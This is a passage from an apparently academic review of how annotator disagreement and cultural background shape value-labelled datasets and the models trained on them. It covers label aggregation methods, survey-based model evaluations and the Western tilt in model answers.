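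The reasons annotators give can also show that they were answering different questions. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports that annotators often chose different labels because they had focused on different parts of the content, and that about 13% of the time they chose the same label but understood the text differently. The same could happen with values. Two annotators could label a passage "security" when one has the family's safety in mind and the other the nation's, and an agreement score would count this as agreement.

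When annotators give no written reasons for their labels, the pattern of their mistakes can still help explain why they disagree. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels for political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" throughout the project, probably because political criticism in Setswana is often indirect. In later batches they mixed up all the labels more often, which the researchers attribute partly to people labelling without much thought. Similarly, if annotators confused tradition with conformity throughout a project, that would suggest ambiguity, whereas if they began to confuse all the values late in the project, that would suggest they were tired.

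### Does culture or the individual matter more?

Individual differences seem to explain more of the disagreement between two people chosen at random than culture does. Readers of the same language wrote morals barely more alike than those of readers in different languages, and people from the same region agreed only slightly more about offensive comments. But "individual differences" here includes everything culture did not explain, and the repeat-labelling studies suggest that a good deal of it is ambiguity and error.

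Yet a cultural difference that only slightly changes how often two people agree can greatly change a dataset's labels. Suppose that 60% of people in one country would label a passage "tradition" and 40% would label it "benevolence", and that in another country the percentages are reversed. Two people from the same country would agree 52% of the time, and two people from different countries would agree 48% of the time. This four-point gap would be hard to notice in a small study. But with 101 annotators from the first country, the majority would choose "tradition" about 98% of the time, and with 101 from the second, it would nearly always choose "benevolence". With only three annotators, the first country's majority would choose "tradition" just 65% of the time, and chance would hide much of the difference between the countries.

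The size of the effect also depends on the text. If 95% of people in both countries see benevolence in a passage about a nurse, it won't matter much where the annotators live. Culture affects the final label more when opinion is almost evenly divided and leans different ways in different places. The average effect can therefore be small even when the effect on a few passages about, say, religion or duties to parents is large.

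How much of the disagreement appears cultural also depends on how researchers measure culture. Wu and Piper used language and location, Davani and colleagues used world regions, and Orlikowski and colleagues used demographic categories within one country. Each method puts very different people in the same group. A devout farmer and a secular student in Egypt would both count as Arabic readers, and any difference between their labels would count as individual. Davani and colleagues note that they did not analyse divisions specific to particular regions, such as caste. If researchers grouped people by religion, caste or whether they grew up in a village, some differences that now look individual might turn out to be cultural.

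## What the choice of texts and annotators does to trained models

If annotators in one country label a passage "tradition" and annotators in another label it "benevolence", models trained on the two sets of labels should learn different things. Most researchers who study this compare finished models' answers with national opinion surveys. This is easy to do, but it can't show directly whether the training data caused the answers. A few researchers have tested that by varying a single model's training data and measuring how its answers changed.

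### Turning a survey into a test

Researchers usually compare models with the World Values Survey, which is based on interviews with people in dozens of countries. In its 2017–2022 round, respondents rated how justifiable 19 kinds of behaviour are, including divorce and cheating on taxes. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) averaged the ratings for each of 55 countries and rescaled them to run from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable). They then prompted 20 language models to recall a country's norms about a behaviour, reason about whether people there accept it, and score it on the same scale. They asked each question five times, averaged the scores, and calculated their correlation with the survey across all 1,045 combinations of country and behaviour.

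The best models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, scored 0.90 and 0.89. The average across all models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest.

A model can reach correlations this high with little information about how countries differ. If people nearly everywhere object to bribery more than to divorce, a model could give all 55 countries the same 19 scores, and those scores could still correlate well with the survey. The regional gap is also hard to interpret, because models may have learned less about non-Western countries, but correlations also tend to be lower wherever people's ratings vary less from one behaviour to the next.

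*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models know how countries differ. It checked whether models' scores varied most on the behaviours that divide countries most, and found no significant match for any of five models. All five were very small by current standards, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

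*EvalMORAAL* also asked models to predict what people in a country think. A model can correctly predict what Egyptians think of divorce without reflecting those views when a user asks for marriage advice. To find which views a model expresses by default, researchers have to ask questions that don't name a country.

### The Western tilt

Earlier studies found that models lean Western by default. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Durmus and colleagues, which showed that models' answers to survey questions were closest to opinion in places such as the United States and some European and South American countries. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues that found models closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

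Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, used everyday requests instead of survey questions. They recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 requests, such as one for travel advice, and chose among four replies. For most requests, the researchers prepared one reply at each end of a value dimension and one in between. The two main dimensions, taken from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, were traditional versus secular-rational values and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

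The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely, and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the two dimensions. People's average choices centred on the balanced replies but spread in every direction. The models' English answers lay almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that contained only 41% of the people's scores.

People's results were more spread out than the models' partly because of the method. Each person saw only about seven requests on each dimension (if the requests were evenly split), while each model answered all of them. An average of seven choices varies a good deal by chance, so even people with identical tastes would have had different averages. But chance can't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way when people did not.

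### Why survey scores are fragile

Small changes in method can alter a model's score a lot. *EvalMORAAL* asked each model for a number and separately compared the probabilities it gave to sentences such as "In Egypt, divorce is right" and "In Egypt, divorce is wrong". The paper also used a second survey, in which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked eight moral questions in 39 countries. On that survey, Llama 3.3 70B's correlation was 0.59 using the sentence comparison and 0.88 when the model was asked for a number.

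*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, used almost the same sentence method with the same model and surveys. Its correlations were close to zero:

| Llama 3.3 70B, sentence method | World Values Survey | Pew survey |
|---|---|---|
| *EvalMORAAL* | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| *Exploring Cultural Variations* | 0.04 | −0.04 |

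The two papers used slightly different adjectives and may have run the model differently. The difference between their results on the World Values Survey is about three times as large as the gap between Western and non-Western regions in *EvalMORAAL*.

How a study scores people who gave no answer can also distort the comparison. *Exploring Cultural Variations* counted "don't know" as 0 on a scale where 1 means "never justifiable", so a country where many people declined to answer would seem stricter than it is.

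Models also sometimes decline to answer. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that direct survey questions often elicit neutral or cautious replies. The paper instead uses dilemmas set at home, at work or in a legal setting, each with two options that represent opposite values. This produces an answer every time, but it may be one the model would never have given if it could hedge.

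Even a perfectly reliable survey test couldn't show whether particular texts caused a model's cultural bias. The bias might come from the mix of web pages, the examples of good answers, the people who rated the answers, or the developer's safety rules, and two finished models usually differ in all of these.

### Do a new language and a nationality help?

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a question in Arabic, for example, gets a more Arab answer from a model. It used 101 questions from the World Values Survey, seven languages and 13 countries. One prompt changed only the language. The others also told the model that the user came from a particular country, asked it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict what such a person would say.

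The researchers measured how far the model's answer was from people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared this with the distance for the model's ordinary English answer. The table shows the percentage reduction in that distance, calculated from the researchers' averages. Negative figures mean the answers moved further from people's.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
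|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | −1% | −3% | 3% | −11% |
| User's country | 2% | 6% | 10% | −2% |
| Answer as a person from there | 9% | 6% | 16% | 6% |
| Predict a person's answer | 21% | 6% | 20% | 11% |

Changing only the language made three of the four models slightly worse. Their answers changed, but on average they did not move closer to those of the people who speak the language. Zhang and colleagues found a somewhat weaker tilt in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. The two results are compatible because a model can become more traditional in Hindi without matching what Hindi speakers believe on each question.

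Naming a nationality helped more, especially when the model only had to predict. The reductions could not have reached 100%, because the number of answers works out to one per question for each model, prompt and country. If 60% of Jordanians say yes to a question and the model also says yes, the distance between them is still 0.4.

The gains were largest for religion, gender roles and work, and small for democracy and trust in institutions. National stereotypes are most familiar for religion and gender, so a model may be using stereotypes that happen to be roughly right on average. Gemini's score should also be treated with caution because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions.

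Liu and colleagues report that in Tao's study, naming a culture in the prompt improved the match for 71–81% of countries in later models such as GPT-4o. This doesn't conflict with the modest reductions in the table, because the figure counts every country that improved, however slightly.

### One model, two training sets

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) experimented on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. The models had learned from a large amount of general text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers made copies of each model and trained each copy on either WildChat or Alpaca, two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that a language model wrote.

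At intervals during training, the models answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92% of them.

The two datasets produced different stances from the same starting point. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These changes fit the datasets, since among the examples related to the test topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

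Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was meant to teach an opinion about immigration. WildChat's neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. A developer who trains on another model's answers may therefore copy that model's stance without noticing. If many developers do this, it could help explain why Zhang and colleagues found 21 models leaning the same way.

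The experiment shows that the choice of texts matters, but it doesn't show that culture matters, because the datasets differ in style, length and origin as well as in stance. It also leaves out the models' earlier training on general text, so it can't show how much of a model's outlook comes from the web pages that audits examine.

### When preference labels change nothing

Developers usually continue with preference training, in which people or models compare two answers and the model learns to favour the kind they prefer. Bhatia and colleagues tried three training methods on two widely used preference datasets and concluded that this stage changed the models' stances very little, although it seems the obvious stage for annotators' values to enter.

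The researchers' own figures show some exceptions. On climate change, one method, SimPO, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27, more than the 0.15 that they had treated as a real effect of Alpaca on immigration. Most of the changes were smaller, plausibly because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differed in length, tone or style and seldom took opposite sides. If two answers are equally secular, for example, an annotator's choice between them can't teach a model anything about religion.

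To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained the smallest Llama model to prefer the supportive ones. For immigration, the results depended heavily on the method:

| Training method | Change in probability of a supportive answer |
|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 |
| SimPO | +0.15 |
| DPO | +0.53 |

PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the model learns to increase

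reward − β × distance from the starting model

When β is large, the penalty can cancel out the labels' effect, and lowering β allowed larger shifts. SimPO mostly stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers once it reaches a set margin, while DPO keeps widening it. DPO worked best when the model already leaned towards the preferred side. When the researchers swapped the labels so that opposing answers won, DPO moved the model only part of the way. The same labels can therefore have a large effect or none, and a failure to change a model doesn't prove that the annotators had no distinctive values.

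Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing which answers were available to compare. When they drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set contained a traditional one only about 15% of the time, but this rose to 60% when they asked the model for four answers that "represent diverse values".

They used both kinds of answers to train models towards each end of the two value dimensions. Models fine-tuned on the ordinary answers expressed the target value better than the original model in only about half of comparisons, no better than chance. Those fine-tuned on the more varied answers did so in roughly 70–90%. GPT-4o, not people, chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn values from varied answers, but not how well they would learn from human annotators' choices. It suggests that recruiting annotators from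 more countries will achieve little if they all choose from the same narrow range of answers.

### Training on one country's answers

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, came closer to the ideal experiment, which would vary only the country. They started with survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into realistic requests for advice, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, all in English.

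The researchers then used DPO to train one copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They tested the models on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a separate study of middle managers that scores societies on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. GPT-5 Mini scored the models' answers on the same dimensions, and the researchers measured how far each model's scores were from its country's GLOBE scores.

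Training reduced this error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model where the user came from reduced it by 1.4–6.3%, which was not statistically significant. Wedgwood and colleagues found similar results with the same sort of prompt, so both studies suggest that mentioning a user's country does little by itself.

Human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan read pairs of answers and picked the one more typical of values in their country. They chose the trained model's answer over the original's 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil. The Brazilian result could be chance. The researchers had selected dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker for ordinary requests.

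It is harder to tell how much of the improvement was specific to each country. The trained models remained very alike, with only about 18% of the variation found between the countries' real profiles. All five may have shifted away from the original model in much the same way, and that shift could have brought each of them closer to its target. Scoring the Indian model against Japan's profile, and the Japanese model against India's, would help to settle this.

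A control test gives some support to both explanations. The researchers trained another model on data made in the same way but from general invented characters rather than Indian survey answers. Its error for India fell by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for a model trained on the same amount of survey-based data. The Indian answers evidently reduced the error further, although data without them also helped.

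The training data also includes opinions that many developers would refuse to teach. When a respondent said that men have more right to jobs than women, the language models wrote advice defending that view. Yet the trained models' scores on gender equality hardly changed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama's earlier safety training may have limited the change. Labels from a country may therefore have less effect where they contradict the developer's earlier training.

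### Does it matter who gives the feedback?

*PLURAL* used survey respondents' values but not their own writing or ratings. For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues also trained Llama on Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected from 3,603 people in five countries. This brought the model moderately closer to India's profile but not to Brazil's, although the dataset had more data for Brazil. The participants chose answers to all sorts of requests, and their reasons may often have had little to do with national values.

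*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records feedback from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants talked to 21 language models about subjects of their choice, including ones that divide their communities, and rated the replies. Everyone spoke English, and the group was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Different groups of people preferred different models. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia. However, random groups of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings, so some of these differences may be noise. Rankings also changed with the subject of the conversation.

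In another test, the researchers had a small group pick the model with the highest average rating, then measured how much other people liked it. When only American men chose, the result tended to be worse for everyone else than when a representative group chose. When only white Americans chose, the population as a whole did slightly better, but non-white people did worse. No model pleased everybody, and even the American group's most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time, usually out of four models.

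Kirk and colleagues chose among existing models and did not train new ones. They found that the choice of judges can change which model wins, but that choice might have a larger or smaller effect on models trained on the judges' ratings.

Some developers also train models on written principles. Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution, drafted mainly by its own staff, so the values in it are largely one American company's view of how an assistant should behave. In a 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, the company instead gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans.

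The *PRISM* participants also wrote principles for a model. Common themes were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness, which people could endorse even if they disagreed completely about abortion. Participants also disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of this at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

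### Closer to the average, further from the people

A model can match a country's average opinion and still misrepresent its people. Ziaei tested this by giving models short descriptions of real survey respondents from 12 countries, including their age, religion and general outlook, and asking for each person's answers to six questions. As well as counting correct answers, Ziaei measured how much of the variety in people's answers survived:

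spread retained = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

A value of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and 0 means that it gives everyone the same answer. These are the results for successive versions of one large Llama model:

| Version | Correct answers | Spread retained |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 50.3% | 1.22 |
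| After instruction training | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| After a final round of reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 |
| Preference-trained version, further trained on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 |

Instruction training removed about half the spread in the model's answers and hardly improved accuracy. The original model's answers varied more but were on average further from the right ones, so it was not necessarily a better guide to individuals. Training on survey answers raised accuracy but reduced the spread again. The resulting model was only about five percentage points more accurate than a program that always gives each question's most common answer, which would be right 52.6% of the time.

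Predicting each person's answer accurately conflicts with showing the variety of answers in a group. Suppose 60% of the people who fit a description agree with a statement. A model that predicts "agree" for all of them will be right more often than one that predicts "disagree" for some, but it will make the group look unanimous. Making the model choose its words more randomly changed only 3.7% of the answers and left the spread almost the same.

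The loss was uneven. The survey-trained model kept 70–87% of the spread for Western-type countries but only 11% for Nigeria. The exact figure for Nigeria may not be reliable because it rests on six questions, and a smaller model from the Qwen family showed only a slight gap between the two groups of countries. Overall, the large model's answers had moved closer to people's by the usual distance measure, even though it now gave the same answers for nearly all the Nigerians. A test that reported only distance and accuracy would therefore have counted the training as an improvement.

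## Building value datasets when annotators disagree

Training removed much of the variety in people's answers in Ziaei's experiment, but dataset builders often remove it earlier, when they turn several annotators' labels into one. They have six main ways to handle disagreement:

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion until agreement | One label that everyone accepts | The first, independent readings, unless someone saves them |
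| Majority vote | The most common reading | Minority readings and the size of the split |
| Consensus filtering | Passages with a clear answer | Contested passages |
| Soft labels | The share of annotators behind each reading | Who chose which reading |
| A model per annotator | Each person's pattern of labelling | Little, but it needs many labels from each person |
| Flagging contested passages | Where people disagree | The competing readings, unless the builder stores them too |

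### What votes and filters discard

Suppose 80% of a population would label a passage "tradition" and the rest would label it "benevolence". If a builder picks five annotators at random and they work independently, all five will agree about 33% of the time, nearly always on "tradition" (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328). A unanimity rule therefore discards the passage about two times out of three, although most people would label it the same way. If the rule allows one dissenter, the passage is kept about 74% of the time.

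| How the population divides | Survives a unanimity rule | Survives a one-dissent rule | Majority vote records the minority reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 77% | 98% | 0.1% |
| 80–20 | 33% | 74% | 6% |
| 70–30 | 17% | 56% | 16% |
| 60–40 | 9% | 42% | 32% |

Losses on this scale do occur. Frazier and colleagues discarded about two in five passages even with milder rules. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people judge each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. An automated judge matched people's verdicts best where the people agreed with each other, so testing it only on unanimous items would have overstated how well it matched people.

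Majority vote keeps every passage but doesn't record how the annotators split. With five annotators, a reading that 30% of people hold wins the vote about 16% of the time. With 25 annotators it wins less than 2% of the time, and with 101 almost never. Hiring more annotators makes the label a more reliable record of the most common reading but removes the minority reading almost completely.

Recruiting annotators from more countries doesn't solve this if the rule stays the same. Suppose that 95% of people in one country read a passage as "tradition", but only 20% do in another. Five annotators from the first country would all agree 77% of the time. If one of the five came from the second country, that would fall to 16%, so a unanimity rule would usually delete the passage. A majority vote would keep it and label it "tradition" about 99% of the time, so the annotator from the second country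 would have almost no chance of changing the label.

Filtering still suits tests that need clear answers, such as ETHICS and JETHICS, but not datasets meant to teach a model where people's values differ.

### Talking until everyone agrees

In *CIVICS*, Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) used discussion to label 699 statements about immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy. They took the statements from governments, news agencies, rights groups and similar sources in nine national settings to see how language models respond to them. Five of the researchers did the labelling, three to each statement.

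The annotators first labelled 50 statements each and used the results to agree on a list of values. They then worked alone, and 14.55% of the statements were flagged for discussion by at least one annotator. When they met, they found that many of their differences came from labelling habits. For a call to fight new "LGBTphobic legislation", two annotators had picked only the closest match, "anti-discrimination", while the third had listed every relevant label, including "sexuality equality" and "gender inclusivity". The group decided to include every relevant label from then on, and added some that had been missing, such as "human dignity".

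Everyone then revised their labels, and the group discussed the 156 statements on which they differed. That is about 50 more than anyone had flagged. An annotator flags a statement when she is unsure about it, but she can't know that a colleague has confidently chosen something else. Builders therefore need to compare the labels themselves instead of relying on annotators to report problems. At the end, all three annotators had chosen identical sets of labels for 638 statements, or 91.3%. (The paper gives 93.72%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

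This kind of discussion is good at clearing up confusion about the task, but it can't supply a perspective that none of the annotators has. All five were White, aged between 25 and 45, and based in the US, the UK or the EU. Pistilli and colleagues had included Turkish partly to move beyond Western perspectives, and some of their English statements came from Singapore. Each language had at least one researcher who knew it well, but a group this similar could agree about a Turkish statement and still read it differently from most people in Turkey.

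They also based their labels on international human rights documents. These labels suit statements by governments and rights groups but would be a rather poor fit for a folk tale about obeying one's father. Dataset builders who have annotators discuss their labels can limit the loss by saving each person's labels from before the discussion.

### Training on the split

If three of five annotators choose "tradition" and two choose "benevolence", the soft label is 0.6 and 0.4. During training, a model gives its own probability for each value, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

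loss = −Σ *p* log *q*

Here *p* is the share of annotators who chose a value, *q* is the model's probability for that value, and Σ means adding up the results for all the values. With the soft label above, a model that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of −(0.6 × log 0.9 + 0.4 × log 0.1), or 0.98, using natural logarithms. A majority label would instead set *p* to 1 for tradition and 0 for benevolence. The table compares the two:

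| Model's probabilities (tradition, benevolence) | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the annotators' split. With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of tradition, although two of the five annotators chose something else. (This version of the formula treats the values as alternatives. If a passage can express several at once, builders can calculate a separate yes-or-no loss for each value.)

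*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and naming the object in a photograph. Soft labels brought the models' predictions closer to the split in annotators' answers on all three. The paper reports an average improvement of 32%, but its detailed results show 32% for photographs, 16% for politeness and 13% for sentence pairs, an average of about 20%. Accuracy at predicting the most common answer rose from 51.8% to 55.3% for sentence pairs and hardly changed for the other two tasks. Soft labels therefore had no clear drawback in these tests, though none involved values.

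*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that models trained on yes-or-no labels had the best F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. Models trained on soft labels were better at matching how divided the annotators were. This is unsurprising, because F1 turns every prediction into a yes or a no. The yes-or-no labels in this study counted an emotion as present if *any* annotator had chosen it, rather than a majority. This keeps every minority reading but gives one careless click the same weight as a unanimous choice.

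Soft labels are also unreliable when there are few annotators. If a population is split 70–30, five people drawn from it can never show that split exactly, and about 17% of the time they will all agree, making the passage look uncontroversial. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) tested an alternative on photographs. On each pass through the data, the model was shown one annotator's vote for each photograph. A model trained this way on the passage above would see "tradition" about 60% of the time, so its average loss would be the same as with the soft label.

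With five votes per photograph, this reduced the error in predicting the full split from 0.586 to 0.560. Each version had only five runs, too few for the difference to pass a strict test for multiple comparisons. With all the votes, the two methods did about equally well (0.505 and 0.510), and both did much better than majority labels (0.728). For a builder, the choice between these two methods therefore matters much less than keeping the individual votes.

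A more basic limitation is that the shares describe only the people who did the annotating. If four out of five annotators are American, a soft label of 0.8 for "tradition" may mean that Americans see tradition in the text and others don't, or that one person in five disagrees whatever their nationality.

### Learning how one person reads

To tell those cases apart, builders have to record which annotator gave each label. They can then train a separate model on each person's labels, but few datasets have enough labels from each person. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Majority Voting* that in one well-known emotion dataset, some annotators labelled 4,800 items and others only three. One hate speech dataset had more than 8,000 annotators.

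One solution is to group annotators who tend to agree and model each group. For example, the 11 people who labelled posts in Nigerian Pidgin were sorted into three groups. This method doesn't require knowing anyone's age or nationality, so it could pick up divisions that the dataset's builder never thought to ask about. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech, modelling groups gave better results than taking the majority vote or modelling each annotator separately.

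However, Belay and colleagues scored all the methods by how well they predicted the majority's label. Their results show that knowing about minority views can help predict that label, but not that the models represent those minorities well. A fairer test would measure how well each group's model predicts that group's own labels on new texts.

Epstein and colleagues tested this for individuals. They wanted to predict how a particular person would rate a post for each of Schwartz's 19 values without asking them to label hundreds of posts, so they looked for a few questions that would reveal the most about how people differ.

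For this calibration step, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which gave 570 combinations of post and value. The researchers subtracted each combination's average rating from its individual ratings, leaving only the differences between people. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, and 25 patterns accounted for 86% of the variation. From each pattern, the researchers took the combination of post and value that stood out most and turned it into a question. All 1,079 participants in the main study answered these 25 questions.

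The researchers also trained GPT-4o to predict average ratings, using 600 posts on which people had agreed relatively well. Finally, for each value, they trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged) to combine GPT-4o's predictions for a post with a person's 25 answers. These are the average rank correlations with an individual's ratings of new posts:

| Compared with one person's ratings | Correlation |
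|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after training on average ratings | 0.294 |
| Personalised classifier | 0.334 |

The personalised classifier matched people's ratings better than other people did, but about 70% of the improvement from 0.201 to 0.334 came from the trained GPT-4o, which gives the same answer for everyone. The remaining 30% came from personalisation using the 25 questions. Like the models in Wu and Piper's study of story morals, the trained GPT-4o benefits from staying close to the average reading.

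The classifier was tested on new posts, but it had already trained on the same people's ratings of other posts. Someone's 25 answers may be distinctive enough to identify them, much as unusual combinations of demographic traits were for Orlikowski and colleagues. The classifier may therefore work less well for people whose ratings it hasn't trained on, and the questions were designed for those people. None of the questions covered humility, although it was one of the values people disagreed about most.

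Dobrinoiu and colleagues tried to predict which values a student would label in a text from that student's other annotations. For each of 50 survey answers, they told a language model what sentiment, emotions, argument and topic the student had marked in it, and what the same student had marked in similar answers. With ten examples, the average F1 score for predicting that student's value labels rose from about 0.22 to 0.35. This has limited practical use, because a student who has already annotated a text in four ways could also be asked which values it expresses.

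### Predicting where people will disagree

Builders with a fixed budget have to choose between labeling many passages a few times each and labeling fewer passages many times each. They could start with three annotators per passage and add more wherever those three disagree. But if a passage divides the population 70–30, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree about 37% of the time, so this method would miss many contested passages. A program that could predict disagreement from the text would help find them.

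Homayounirad and colleagues trained models to do this on arguments labelled by four annotators, using the eight most common values. Their best model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. When it predicted disagreement, it was right about 84% of the time, and it found about 76% of the disagreements. Models that predicted each annotator's labels and then compared the predictions scored only 0.25 to 0.36.

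The comparison favours the first method. The researchers gave that method equal numbers of contested and uncontested examples by paraphrasing examples of the rarer kind. They couldn't do the same for the second method, because each argument had several value labels, and adding examples for one value would have changed the balance for the others. The score for random guessing also depends on how common disagreement is, so 0.51 may be too high a standard for the second method.

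Still, 0.80 is good enough for choosing which passages to send to more annotators. The best model did worst on the values that divided annotators most, such as achievement, so a builder should also send out a random sample of unflagged passages to check what the model misses. All four annotators had Western backgrounds, and the model learned from their disagreements, so it might not flag a passage about arranged marriage that all four read the same way.

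### Language models as annotators

Language models label text quickly and cheaply, but whether they recognise values well enough to replace human annotators depends partly on how researchers prompt them. Chen and colleagues found that models did better when they scored all the moral foundations together rather than separately. On Reddit comments, the F1 score roughly doubled for authority and nearly tripled for sanctity. Adding definitions or asking for reasons did not significantly improve on this.

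Some of the models' apparent mistakes are also debatable. A model labeled the sentence "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships" as "liberty", and the human annotators did not. The scoring counted this as an error, though many readers would agree with the model's label.

Chetvergov and colleagues used their 1,000 Russian texts to find out which of Schwartz's ten values models confuse. The 20 models in the main analysis chose the expected value 68% of the time on average, and the best of them, Gemma-4-26B, did so 86% of the time. About half of the errors were between neighbours on Schwartz's circle, but many of the confusions went mainly in one direction:

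| Expected value | Value the models chose instead | How often | How often the reverse happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

If models confuse two values equally often in both directions, the errors roughly cancel out in the label counts, but one-way confusions skew them. Tradition was the expected value for 10% of the texts but made up only 6.7% of the models' answers. A dataset builder who used these models to label folk tales could conclude that the tales contain little tradition and a good deal of conformity, because the models had treated inherited customs as obedience.

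A majority vote among several models wouldn't reliably fix this, since many of them confused the same values. The severity of these confusions varied a lot between models, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. Builders should therefore test the exact model they plan to use against labels from people who know the texts' culture.

The study's results may overstate or understate how well models perform in practice. Its texts were unusually clear, so models would probably do worse on ordinary writing. But the models received only the names of the values, and they might have done better with the human annotators' guide. Most of the models named in the results are also small or medium-sized, and the largest current models may make fewer of these errors.

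*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how language models, trained coders and crowd workers classified the same texts under the same instructions. Models agreed with people more when people agreed with each other, and all three kinds of annotator disagreed mostly about the same texts. A builder could therefore use disagreement between several models as a cheap way to find passages that need more human readers. But asking one model five times can't replace asking five people, because the model's answers can be nearly identical where people's would differ.

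### Acting on a divided label

A machine that has to act can't follow 60% of one reading and 40% of another. Somebody must eventually choose a single answer, and a majority vote is a familiar way to do it, so keeping every annotator's label may seem pointless.

Recording what people said and deciding what to do are separate steps. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI development using social choice theory, which studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. It treats labelling as one point where preferences are combined and the finished system's behaviour as another, and notes that different groups may deserve different weights at different points. Replacing the votes with a majority label makes it impossible to apply different weights later, while keeping the votes still lets anyone who has them work out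 the majority.

Keeping the votes can also change what a system decides to do. Suppose that 70% of annotators think an action is fine and 30% think it is seriously wrong, and that a developer judges doing something seriously wrong to be five times as bad as needlessly holding back. If the developer treats the shares as probabilities, acting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, while holding back has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The system should therefore hold back, even though the majority label is "fine". In other cases it might do better to ask the user, or to explain that people disagree.

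This doesn't settle how bad each kind of mistake should be considered, and treating a 30% minority as a 30% chance of being right is itself a moral assumption. Acting on the majority label also means making assumptions, namely that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that every annotator counts equally. Separating the two steps lets people see these assumptions and argue about them.

### What the documentation should state

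Later users can make these choices only if they know how the builder made the dataset. The documentation should state:

- where the texts came from, who wrote or translated them, and how many the builder removed at each stage and why;
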